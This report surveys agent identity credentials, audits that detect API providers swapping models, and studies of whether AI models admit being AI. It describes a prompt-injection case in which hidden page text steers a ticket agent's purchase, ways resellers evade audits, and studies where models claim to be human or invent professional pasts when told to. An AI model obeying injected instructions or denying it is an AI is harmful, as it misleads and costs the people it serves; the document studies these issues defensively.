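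*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) specifies a format for such chains, the Agent Identity Protocol. The principal signs the first block, which sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry time and how many times agents may pass the task on. Each agent that delegates adds a block signed with its own key, naming the next agent and the purpose. The new block can narrow the permissions, but verification fails if it widens them. For the Oslo trip, the traveller's block might permit flight searches and purchases of up to 200 euros until midnight on Thursday. The ticket agent could then add a block that lets a fare-comparison agent search for one hour but spend nothing. At the end, the agent that did the work can append its result and costs.

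OAuth, which people commonly use to give an app limited access to an online account, works well when access is handed over only once. But only the server that issues an OAuth token can narrow its permissions, and Prakash objects that exchanging one token for another leaves no record of the original chain of handovers. In the Agent Identity Protocol, the agent holding a token can narrow the token's permissions without contacting anyone.

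In Prakash's test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the extra checks added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time. The software rejected all 600 attacks in a separate test, but Prakash chose the attacks, so this mainly shows that the software enforces its own rules.

Enforcing those rules perfectly would still not protect the traveller's total budget. If Atlas gave four agents tokens with a limit of $1,500 each, the agents could spend $6,000 together. Each token would be within Atlas's $5,000 limit, so a service that saw only one chain would find nothing wrong. A single agent could also present the same token to two airlines within a minute. Somebody has to keep a running total, and a bank or card network is well placed to do it because the payments pass through its systems.

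Cancelling a token raises a similar problem. A service that verifies tokens without contacting anyone cannot learn that the traveller has cancelled one, but checking a central list makes every purchase take longer. Subramanian and Sengupta think the delay is usually acceptable, and they keep tokens short-lived.

### Who vouches for what

An agent card is a file describing an agent's identity and skills, used in A2A, Google's protocol for agents that exchange tasks. The agent's own maker usually vouches for what the card says. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that signing a card protects only its integrity, so a signature shows that the card hasn't been altered but not that its claims are true. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a security firm's finding that a malicious agent could use a misleading card to win most of the available tasks without breaking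 any identity check. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a draft format for a similar card for agents that sign web requests.

A domain-based identity has some outside support because the system of domain names and certificates establishes who controls a web domain. Prakash uses domains for long-lived agents and has each agent sign its own identity document. He argues that the signature reveals tampering even if an intruder takes over the domain. But only readers who already know the genuine key can detect the tampering, since the intruder could publish a new key and sign a new document with it.

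Decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, let an agent's controller create an identity without a central registry. In AgentDID, the controller generates the keys and registers the identifier on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. A separate issuer signs claims about the agent, such as what it has permission to do. When the agent presents these claims, it also signs a fresh number chosen by the verifier, so nobody can replay an old presentation. The identifier by itself proves only control of a key. The reliability of the claims depends on the issuer, and Xu and colleagues assume that issuers do their job correctly. Prakash objects that a verifier needs some outside reason to trust a DID, which reintroduces central authorities.

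Payment mandates record what a shopper has agreed to buy. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, explains that a mandate in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) starts open and closes once the checkout is final. The closed mandate records that the user or agent authorised a specific amount for a specific purchase. The user need not be present when the mandate closes. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, on instructions its user approved earlier.

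Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent framework adds proof of who the shopper is. According to the FIDO Alliance, it combines her verified identity, her instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record, and she must pass a biometric check before the agent can buy anything. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies earlier in the purchase. Agents sign their web requests so that merchants can recognise which agents Visa has approved.

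| Credential | Who vouches, and for what | What a cheat could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The maker, for the agent's identity and skills | Claim skills the agent lacks |
| Domain-based identity | Whoever controls the domain, for the agent's key | Start again under a new domain |
| Decentralised identifier | The controller for the key, an issuer for other claims | Get a careless issuer to sign a false claim |
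| Delegation token | The principal and each delegating agent, for the powers granted | Spend the same allowance twice |
| AP2 mandate | The user or agent, for the terms of a purchase | Make a poor purchase that meets the terms |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa for the agent, the operator for the request | Behave well until Visa approves the agent |

### What a valid credential leaves open

If the ticket agent has all these credentials, the airline can establish that the holder of a particular key signed the request and that a particular traveller authorised the agent to spend up to 200 euros on a flight. But it cannot tell which model chose the flight, because the operator can replace the model or rewrite its instructions and keep signing with the same key. Otsuka and colleagues therefore distinguish the identity of a model from that of the configured agent, the running process and the authority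 it has received. Developers publish descriptions of their models, but these provide no cryptographic guarantee that an operator is running the model described. Such a guarantee would require other methods, such as hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software running on it.

Credentials also don't show that an agent is competent. An agent can sign its requests correctly and still confuse two cities called Portland. Otsuka and colleagues add that, because a model's outputs are partly random, proof of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Xu and colleagues try to go further by having the verifier request evidence of an agent's current state, including its context and workload. This might reveal that an agent has lost track of its task or taken on too much work, but an agent with neither problem can still pick the wrong flight.

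### The confused deputy

Someone can also misdirect a program into misusing its genuine authority. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics to a folder that also contained the company's billing records. A user with no access to those records asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used its own authority to carry out somebody else's request.

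Delegation tokens can prevent Hardy's version of the problem. If the user had needed to supply a token for the file he wanted to write to, the compiler would have had no reason to use its own permission, and the request would have failed.

This remedy works less well for agents built on language models, which take in instructions and data as one body of text. Suppose the ticket agent opens a travel page containing hidden instructions to choose a particular airline's most expensive fare. Planting instructions this way is called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, it will present the traveller's genuine token and sign with its genuine key, so the airline's checks will all succeed. The 200-euro limit still prevents the attacker from making the agent buy a 900-euro ticket, but he can make it pay 199 euros for a flight that someone else sells for 120.

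Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping private keys in a credential wallet, a separate program that signs on the agent's behalf. The language model never has access to the keys, so hostile text cannot make it reveal them. The wallet can also reject requests that break its rules. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that some risk remains, and a misled model could still request a signature for a bad purchase that the rules allow.

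The traveller could approve every step herself. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who work on digital identity there, warn against relying on this. People who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts until they accept one. A single request to approve the final flight and price is easier to take seriously than a dozen requests along the way.

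### Should every agent have a known owner?

The main argument for tying each agent to a known person or organisation is accountability. Fisher and Galluzzo observe that people now commonly share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a customer or her agent carried out a transaction. They want agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

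Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions made a similar argument to NIST. They said organisations must be able to reconstruct events and assign responsibility when an agent fails or exceeds its authority. An agent has no legal standing, so a customer who wants a refund must seek it from a person or a company.

Keys raise a privacy problem because they can be used to track people. If a traveller's agent signs every request with its own key, sites that compare records can follow her around the web. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a role instead of an individual. That protects the customers of a large service, whose requests all carry the same key, but not a student who runs an agent she built herself. Meunier and Major also write that their protocol is the wrong choice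 for an agent that is not meant to identify itself.

Delegation tokens can reveal even more than keys, because they may contain the traveller's plans and budget. Subramanian and Sengupta argue that an airline can sell a seat without knowing the purpose of the trip. They recommend credentials that disclose only the claims a service needs and that prevent services from linking one use of a credential to another. A central list of cancelled tokens would also create a record, since whoever runs it could see when and where services check each token.

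Identification can also lead sites to treat agents less fairly. Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, notes that some sites do not want bots to see commercially sensitive information such as prices. If a price-comparison agent identifies itself honestly, a site could show it different fares from those it shows a person, and the agent would then be unable to do its job.

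The dispute over gatekeeping is harder to settle. Nottingham reports a fear that sites will come to require all bots to authenticate, which would make new ones hard to introduce and could concentrate the market in a few firms. Some people also object that sites would gain finer control over which programs their visitors can use, including accessibility tools. But sites now rely on IP addresses, which already favours large operators. A small operator that rents its servers may lose its reputation whenever its addresses change, and signatures would let it keep that reputation.

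Any operator with a domain can publish a key, so signing requires no one's approval. Lists of approved agents, however, give power to the companies that control them. If most merchants relied on Visa's list, or let a company like Cloudflare decide which signers to admit, a new operator would need that company's approval to do business with those merchants.

Some designs avoid a choice between full identification and none. Pauly (2026) asked the IETF's HTTP working group whether to adopt a draft that would let signers use either pseudonymous keys or identified ones. Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers would also prevent anyone from starting over under a new identifier. Nottingham finds that limiting a bot's excessive traffic does not require knowing its real-world owner, and that auditing its behaviour may not either. The case for requiring a known owner is therefore weak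 when an agent only reads public pages, but much stronger when it makes purchases, since the traveller usually has to identify herself to pay and to board the plane anyway.

### Where the standards stood in late 2026

None of the main standards efforts had produced a finished system for consumer agents. Under the charter in the IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, a working group is to standardise how bots authenticate themselves to websites. The charter excludes authenticating the bots' users, tracking reputations and detecting bots that do not take part. The group was due to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026, but it adopted Meunier and Major's proposal as an official working draft only on 1 September, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The text could still change, and few agent products are known to sign their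 requests.

NIST was at an earlier stage. In February, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked the public basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should include and whether it should be permanent or last for a single task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announced a conference session on 10 November about the agency's next steps. The August post promised further guidance. It recommended existing standards such as OAuth for companies that control their own agents, but described consumer agents as a greater challenge. Fisher and Galluzzo expect people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

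The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced two lines of work in April. A new group, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is studying how users can delegate actions to agents without exposing their passwords. An existing payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Four months later, Fisher and Galluzzo described FIDO's work on credentials that bind agents to users as still in its early phases.

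In the card industry, EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let merchants, card issuers and payment networks see what the consumer authorised, information they do not routinely share today (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments*, 2026). Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are also trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single standard to win, because probably none will. An airline that wants to accept agents may therefore have to support several kinds of credential, each with a different party vouching for the traveller's instructions.

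## Tests of which model is answering

A signed request stays valid even if the travel start-up changes the model behind its ticket agent. The start-up itself may not know which model is running, because many operators rent models through an API, an interface that takes in a prompt and returns text. The company providing the API may be the developer, a cloud firm that hosts a published model, or a reseller that passes requests on. Any of them can serve a different model from the one it bills for.

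### Why a provider might switch models

A reseller that charged for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but forwarded the work to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 would keep the difference in price. Tian's *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) lists Sonnet at $2 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) read and $10 per million written, and Haiku at $0.10 and $0.50. A ticket agent that reads 100,000 tokens of web pages and writes 5,000 would cost 25 cents on Sonnet and 1.25 cents on Haiku.

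Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe subtler forms of substitution. A provider can quantise a model, storing its internal numbers less precisely to save memory, or send requests to another version when the requested one is busy. The provider may mean no harm, but the customer still gets something other than what she chose.

Asking a model for its name is not a reliable test, because models often misname their makers and a provider can add hidden instructions that dictate the answer. When Cai and colleagues instructed Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models to claim to be Llama, they mostly did. Without such instructions, models usually named their family correctly but could not reliably give their size or say whether they were quantised.

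Comparing answers word for word fails too, since most models choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues removed this randomness by having two models always choose the most likely next token. Over 100 prompts, the output they got from commercial services still never exactly matched the output of their own copies of the models, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Auditors therefore have to look for statistical regularities.

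### Recognising a model by its style

The regularities that identify a model are its fingerprint. One way to use them is to train a classifier on labelled text from several models to tell the models apart. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a classifier was right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% for larger and smaller models of one series. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from their 8-bit quantised versions, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance.

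LLMmap, a widely used tool, sends the API a few chosen questions. It converts the answers into a set of numbers, called a fingerprint, and finds the known model with the closest fingerprint in a reference database. If the database lacks the model that is running, the closest match will be the wrong model. A provider can also train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one's fingerprint, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*.

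### Comparing two batches of answers

An auditor can check whether an API serves the named model without identifying any substitute. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether the two batches of responses could have come from the same source.

Their preferred measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the trusted copy completes a sentence with "blue sky today" and "blue sky tonight", while the API returns "grey sky today" and "grey cloud today". The two trusted answers agree in two positions, and so do the two API answers. Across the batches, the four possible pairs agree in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The distance between the batches is then

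(agreement within the first batch) + (agreement within the second) − 2 × (agreement across batches) = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2

Two batches from the same model should have a distance near zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the batches and recalculates the distance. If the original distance exceeds nearly all the recalculated ones, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

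In simulations with about 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation, 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints (each is one model from one provider) from nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, some by as much as Llama differs from an unrelated model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded one of the audited companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that the company did not know of the research before publication.

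A positive result shows only that the outputs differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that the two-sample test flagged Hugging Face's version of a Mistral model every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the rate of flagging to 21%.

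### Ranking one answer among many

Zhu and colleagues propose a test that requires only one API answer per prompt. The auditor gets 100 answers to the same prompt from a local copy of the model, then scores all 101 by how unlikely their wording is according to the local copy. For each token in an answer, the local copy ranks the possible next tokens from most to least likely. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks.

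If the API's answer scores higher than 97 of the 100 local answers, its rank is 0.97. A single high rank is weak evidence of a substitution, because the genuine model sometimes gives unusual answers. But over 100 prompts, the genuine model's ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, while a substitute's ranks will tend to cluster. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures how far the ranks depart from an even spread.

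A provider will find it hard to recognise an audit that uses the ranking test, because the auditor can use ordinary prompts and send each one only once. The two-sample test is easier to spot because it repeats prompts. The ranking test was also usually better at detecting 4-bit quantised models, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. The ranking test requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on Claude or GPT.

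*DiFR* (2025) points out that both tests compare distributions of answers without using a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. An auditor with the provider's seed could try to reproduce a particular answer, but this would require the provider's cooperation.

### How a careful cheat gets through

A provider that expects audits can make them less effective by substituting another model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When one answer in five came from the quantised version, the two-sample test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, as often as it would flag an honest provider. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

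Studies disagree about how easily 8-bit quantisation can be detected, even without mixing. Gao and colleagues detected it fairly well with 250 answers per test. Cai and colleagues detected it less than 20% of the time in smaller models, and Zhu and colleagues mostly failed to detect it with 100 shorter and less random answers. An audit that finds nothing may therefore have used too few answers.

Benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers, are also poor at revealing quantisation. In Cai and colleagues' tests, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge benchmark, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how probable each token was under the model, and these gave a stronger signal in the tests. But these figures vary somewhat with hardware and software, and a provider can stop supplying them. The auditor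 also needs a copy of the model for comparison.

### The shadow API audit

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs". These are resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers do not sell it, and that do not document where their answers come from. The audit identified 17 of them, used in 187 academic papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four have since closed.

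Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap matched 11 of them (45.83%) to a model other than the one the reseller named. Another three matched the named model but lay unusually far from its reference point.

The largest fall in performance occurred at endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly on MedQA, a medical licensing benchmark, when accessed through Google, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. All three resellers' endpoints had the model's fingerprint, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply limited to save money. The low scores are not evidence of a different model, though a customer relying on these endpoints for medical questions would still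 be badly served.

Zhang and colleagues treat a lower score or a failed two-sample test as showing only that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one. They claim evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. Even then, they call the reseller's description of its product deceptive but do not claim that the reseller intended to deceive. The reseller might, for example, have bought mislabelled access from its own supplier.

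Only some of the individual matches fit cost-cutting as an explanation. At two resellers, requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model got answers that resembled its non-reasoning model. At one, GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. These swaps would save money. But another reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and one reseller's GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5. A reseller has no obvious reason to give customers a more expensive model than they paid for, so these two matches may be due to classification errors or careless routing.

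At two resellers, endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet their accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect a much larger gap from such a weak substitute. The match is therefore better evidence that the endpoints did not write like GPT-5 than that they were running GLM-4-9B.

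Chance errors are unlikely to explain all 11 mismatches. Zhang and colleagues set up six test endpoints, three genuine and three with substituted models, and LLMmap wrongly flagged the genuine ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The two-sample test wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutes. But these error rates come from only a few models under controlled conditions. The three resellers were also chosen for their popularity and range of models, so the 45.83% mismatch rate is not an estimate for the whole market.

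### A conversation changes the fingerprint

Tian's experiments, published in November 2026, show that when one model takes over a conversation from another, it starts to write like its predecessor. A model's fingerprint therefore depends partly on the conversation so far, but all the tests above treat it as a fixed property of the model.

A dishonest reseller can exploit this by sending the first four turns of a conversation to the expensive model and the rest to a cheap one. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each request. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, the last four turns accounted for 79% of the tokens read, and switching after the fourth turn cut the bill by 52–61%.

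The switch also makes the cheap model harder to detect. When Haiku answered in its own conversation, a classifier recognised 87% of its replies as not coming from Sonnet. After Haiku took over a conversation from Sonnet, the figure fell to 54%. With DeepSeek as the substitute, it fell from 97% to 72%. Retraining the classifier on such handoffs helped it detect substitutes it had already seen, but not a new one.

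To find the cause, Tian had the earlier turns rewritten in a third model's style without changing their content. The substitute's replies then moved towards that style, which suggests that the substitute was imitating the style of the earlier turns.

Tests that send special questions can mistake genuine models for substitutes. Tian added requests such as "flip a coin" or "pick a random digit" to long conversations and compared the answers with ones from fresh conversations. The questions still exposed the substitutes, but long conversations also changed the genuine models' "random" choices. Gemma's most common digit was 3 in fresh conversations (94% of answers) and 7 in long ones (77%). The test flagged the genuine Gemma in every long conversation and the genuine Sonnet in 28%. The two-sample test, with reference answers from fresh conversations, rejected each of the nine genuine models at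 least 55% of the time.

### Comparing replies to the same conversation

Tian's remedy, LINEUP, is to give the reference model the same history. At each turn under audit, the auditor sends the whole conversation to the official model m times. A classifier scores the m official replies and the reseller's reply by how much they resemble the named model's writing. The auditor then calculates

u = (L + V × (E + 1)) ÷ (m + 1)

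L is the number of official replies that score lower than the reseller's, E is the number that tie with it, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reseller used the named model, its reply comes from the same source as the official ones and is equally likely to take any place in the order of scores, so u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A substitute's replies will tend to score low and give small values of u.

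Suppose the four official replies score 3.0, 2.1, 1.4 and 0.8, and the reseller's scores −0.5. Then L and E are both 0. If V is 0.4, u is 0.4 ÷ 5, or 0.08. This is weak evidence, since an honest reseller's reply would score lowest one time in five. With four official replies, a single turn has at most a 25% chance of detecting a substitute at the usual 5% threshold, however bad the substitute is.

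The auditor therefore combines the values from several turns. If the next three are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.12, the auditor adds the natural logarithms of all four values and multiplies the sum by −2, which gives about 19.1. With an honest reseller, the result would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time, so the auditor concludes that the replies did not come from the named model under the same settings.

Tian tested LINEUP by replacing Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with three other models each. LINEUP wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and detected 81% of substitutions after four turns. Detection ranged from 57% when MiniMax M3 replaced Sol to 97% for each of the other two models that replaced Sol. Auditing four turns took 16 calls to the official model, which cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

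A simple threshold on the classifier's scores did almost as well, with a detection rate of 0.77, when Tian set it using honest conversations recorded at the same time under the same settings. Auditors rarely have such recordings, and LINEUP does not need them. Its performance also fell less when the classifier was weaker.

The official replies must be collected with the same settings as the replies being tested, and at roughly the same time. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late and wrongly flagged 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet sessions. A reseller that knows the scoring method can also generate eight replies and send the one that looks most genuine. In tests on open models, this cut detection from 0.90 to 0.78.

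For the ticket agent, access to the conversation is a bigger obstacle. The auditor has to resend everything the model saw, including the operator's instructions and the contents of web pages. The start-up has all this and could audit its supplier, but the traveller usually sees only the final messages, so she could not audit the start-up. Tian's experiments also used chat. A small trial with an agent's instructions gave similar results, but the agent never used its tools.

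### Do the shadow API findings survive?

Tian's results do little to undermine the evidence against the resellers. The false alarms arose from comparing replies in long conversations with references from fresh ones. Zhang and colleagues used benchmark questions and LLMmap's standard queries, which do not depend on an earlier conversation. Tian found that the two-sample test flagged genuine models only 1–11% of the time when both sets of replies came from fresh conversations. The fall on MedQA is a difference in correct answers, so it does not depend on fingerprints.

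Hidden instructions could still have caused some mismatches. If a reseller adds its own text before each question, the genuine model no longer answers in a fresh context, and its style may shift. Zhang and colleagues say that their methods cannot reliably distinguish these hidden additions from other changes.

The audit may also have missed some substitution. A reseller would have passed if it switched models only late in a conversation, or if it recognised the test questions and sent them to the genuine model. Such questions are easy to recognise. Tian trained a simple classifier that identified 98% of common test questions and mistook 1% of ordinary requests for them. The 11 mismatches are reasonable evidence that something was wrong at many of these endpoints, but the 13 endpoints that matched the right name may still have substituted other models.

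### Proving what ran

A customer could ask the provider for proof of which model is answering instead of inferring it from the text. Hardware attestation can provide this proof using a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The chip signs a record of what is running there, and the customer compares that record with the published identifier of the model she paid for.

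Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip. The protected version produced 15% fewer tokens per second with a single user, but less than 3% fewer with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service operates. Adoption is the greater obstacle, because providers have to install suitable hardware and offer attestation, and outsiders need to be able to inspect the software that runs the model. The customer also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have extracted secret keys from such chips.

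An agent involves more than one model call, and its host, the company whose computers run it, could alter the instructions or results between calls. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifiable execution traces to cover the whole process. An identity document lists the agent's model and tools and specifies how to verify each one. The agent's identifier is a code computed from this document, so declaring a different model changes the identifier. This would allow a track record to be tied to a stable identity. Each output comes with proofs that the listed components produced it.

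Different components can use different kinds of proof. Grigor and colleagues estimate the costs as follows:

| Method | Cost compared with an ordinary run | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs in trusted hardware | 1 to 1.3 times | The chip maker and the sealed environment |
| Trusted hardware relays calls to an outside API | About the same | The chip maker, the sealed environment and the API's owner |
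| Web Proof | 2 to 5 times | A notary and the API's owner |
| Cryptographic proof of the computation | 100 to 10,000 times | The cryptography |
| Several parties repeat the computation | One full run per party | That most of them are honest |

Cryptographic proofs require the least trust, but Grigor and colleagues consider them practical only for small models. For agents that call a commercial API, they favour Web Proofs. The host and an independent notary jointly set up the encrypted connection to the API, so neither can complete it alone. The notary cannot read the messages, but it signs a commitment to them. The host can then reveal selected parts, such as the model's answer, while keeping its API password secret.

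If the start-up calls the developer directly, a Web Proof can show the traveller that the answer came from the developer's server and that the start-up did not alter it, but it cannot show which model the server ran. If the start-up buys from a reseller, the proof shows only what the reseller's server sent, and the reseller may itself have substituted another model. Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services behave as described.

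The host can also withhold results. It could run the ticket agent five times, discard the four cheapest fares and present the fifth with a valid proof.

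## Tests of whether an agent admits to being an AI

A traveller who phones an airline to change her seat may want to know whether she is talking to a person. The quickest way to find out is to ask, but this works only if an AI answers truthfully. Several studies have measured how often AI systems do.

### What people ask when they are unsure

The largest of these studies is *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Its researchers first surveyed a representative sample of 503 UK adults. Of these, 62.6% recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, mostly in customer service. Few mentioned fraud or impersonation, so the researchers also read 50 Reddit discussions, many about scams and fake dating profiles.

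They turned these accounts into short scenarios, such as a bank's chat agent discussing an unfamiliar charge. Then they asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say next if they wanted to find out whether the agent was an AI. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 responses in English, Spanish, French, Hindi or Mandarin.

In only 31% of the responses did participants ask directly. In another 18%, they asked about the speaker's life or background ("Are you married?"), and in 11% they requested something a program might be unable to do, such as a video call. In about 3%, they tried a trick, such as telling the other party to ignore its instructions and supply a pancake recipe. The remaining 37% contained no probe. Some of these participants carried on with the conversation, ended it or checked the company's credentials, while others had misunderstood the task.

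Direct questions were especially rare in dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a human match. The researchers had told all participants to try to find out whether they were talking to an AI, so even fewer people would probably ask outside a study.

### How often models answer truthfully

For the main test, the researchers used only the direct questions. They gave each model a role, such as bank agent, without telling it whether to disclose that it was an AI, and then asked it a participant's question. Another model sorted the replies into clear admissions, evasions and claims to be human. Its labels closely matched human judgements on a sample of 305 replies.

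Among the 17 text models, Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted to being an AI 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 66%, GPT-4o 13% and Mistral Large 8%. The six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. Across the whole evaluation, 35% of replies claimed to be human and 20% failed by being evasive.

The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, 26% versus 18% in text and 37% versus 10% in speech. Haiku answered some questions truthfully only 40% of the time.

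The choice of model still matters, since switching from Mistral Large to Haiku would raise the disclosure rate by 84 percentage points. The model's share of the variation also depends on which models the researchers included. Some of the effect of wording may come from their definition of a direct question, which included requests such as "Can I speak to a real person please?" A caller who says this has not quite asked whether the agent is an AI, and the agent can offer to transfer the call without admitting that it is one.

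The scenario mattered too. Text models admitted to being an AI in only 17% of dating conversations and 23% of financial scams, where the truth would protect people most. The rate was 61% in scenarios with AI companions, whose users already know they are talking to a program. Conversation length had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model could be more or less truthful than at the start, depending on the subject.

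These figures may not hold for later models. *RealityTest* did not include Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, and OpenAI's models had already changed greatly between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Opus 4.6 came out after Haiku 4.5 but scored lower, so newer models are not always more truthful.

### One sentence from the operator

The researchers then tested how robust the best results were by varying the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. They ran this test only in English, on the three highest-scoring text models and the three highest-scoring speech models.

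| Operator's instructions | Direct questions answered with an admission |
|---|---|
| None | 75–91% |
| A role | 52–78% |
| A role, plus "Always stay in character" | Lower than with a role alone |
| A role, plus "Never say you are AI" | 3–27% |

Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% without instructions to below 5% when told to hide that it was an AI.

A model's training therefore matters most when the operator has given no instruction about admitting to being an AI. Models differ widely in that case, and a customer is better off with one that tends to be truthful. But an operator can override that tendency with a single sentence that the customer cannot see. A high score on *RealityTest* is evidence about a model's default behaviour, but gives little assurance about a particular company's agent.

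*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same institute, found the same weakness. It tested six text models with 20 questions about identity. When told to be helpful assistants, all but one of the models nearly always admitted to being an AI. When the instructions described the model as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. Adding an order never to admit being an AI brought every model's rate below 1.5%.

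Gausen and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to disclose when asked. The disclosure rate stayed below 25% when the prompt also contained the order to hide being an AI. An operator that wants to deceive its customers would leave out the instruction to disclose anyway, so a dependable safeguard would have to come from the model's training.

### Personas with a human past

Operators often give an agent a professional persona without meaning to deceive anyone. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested whether 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, acknowledged being AIs when given such personas. Diep asked the models how they had acquired their expertise, and then three related questions, rather than asking whether they were AIs. He counted any answer that acknowledged being an AI.

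Without a persona, the models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8% of answers. With one of four professional personas, they did so in an average of 36.2%. On the first question, models playing a financial adviser acknowledged being an AI 35.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for those playing a neurosurgeon. Some described attending medical school and completing a surgical residency.

The difference may be due to the instructions rather than the profession. They described the neurosurgeon as renowned, with 25 years' experience at leading medical centres, but described the adviser only as having helped hundreds of clients. Leaving out a fact nobody asked for is also less serious than denying it. But an invented residency gives a patient a false reason to believe medical advice, even if she never wonders whether the surgeon is human.

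Diep then tried small changes to the neurosurgeon's instructions. The disclosure rate was 22.7% with the original wording and 66.6% with an added line telling the model to be honest if anyone asked what it really was. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised the rate only to 26.2%, and describing the persona as role-play lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the specific instruction ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points in one model to a rise of 89.5 in another. An honest operator can therefore improve disclosure by adding one line, but it needs to test the result on the model it uses.

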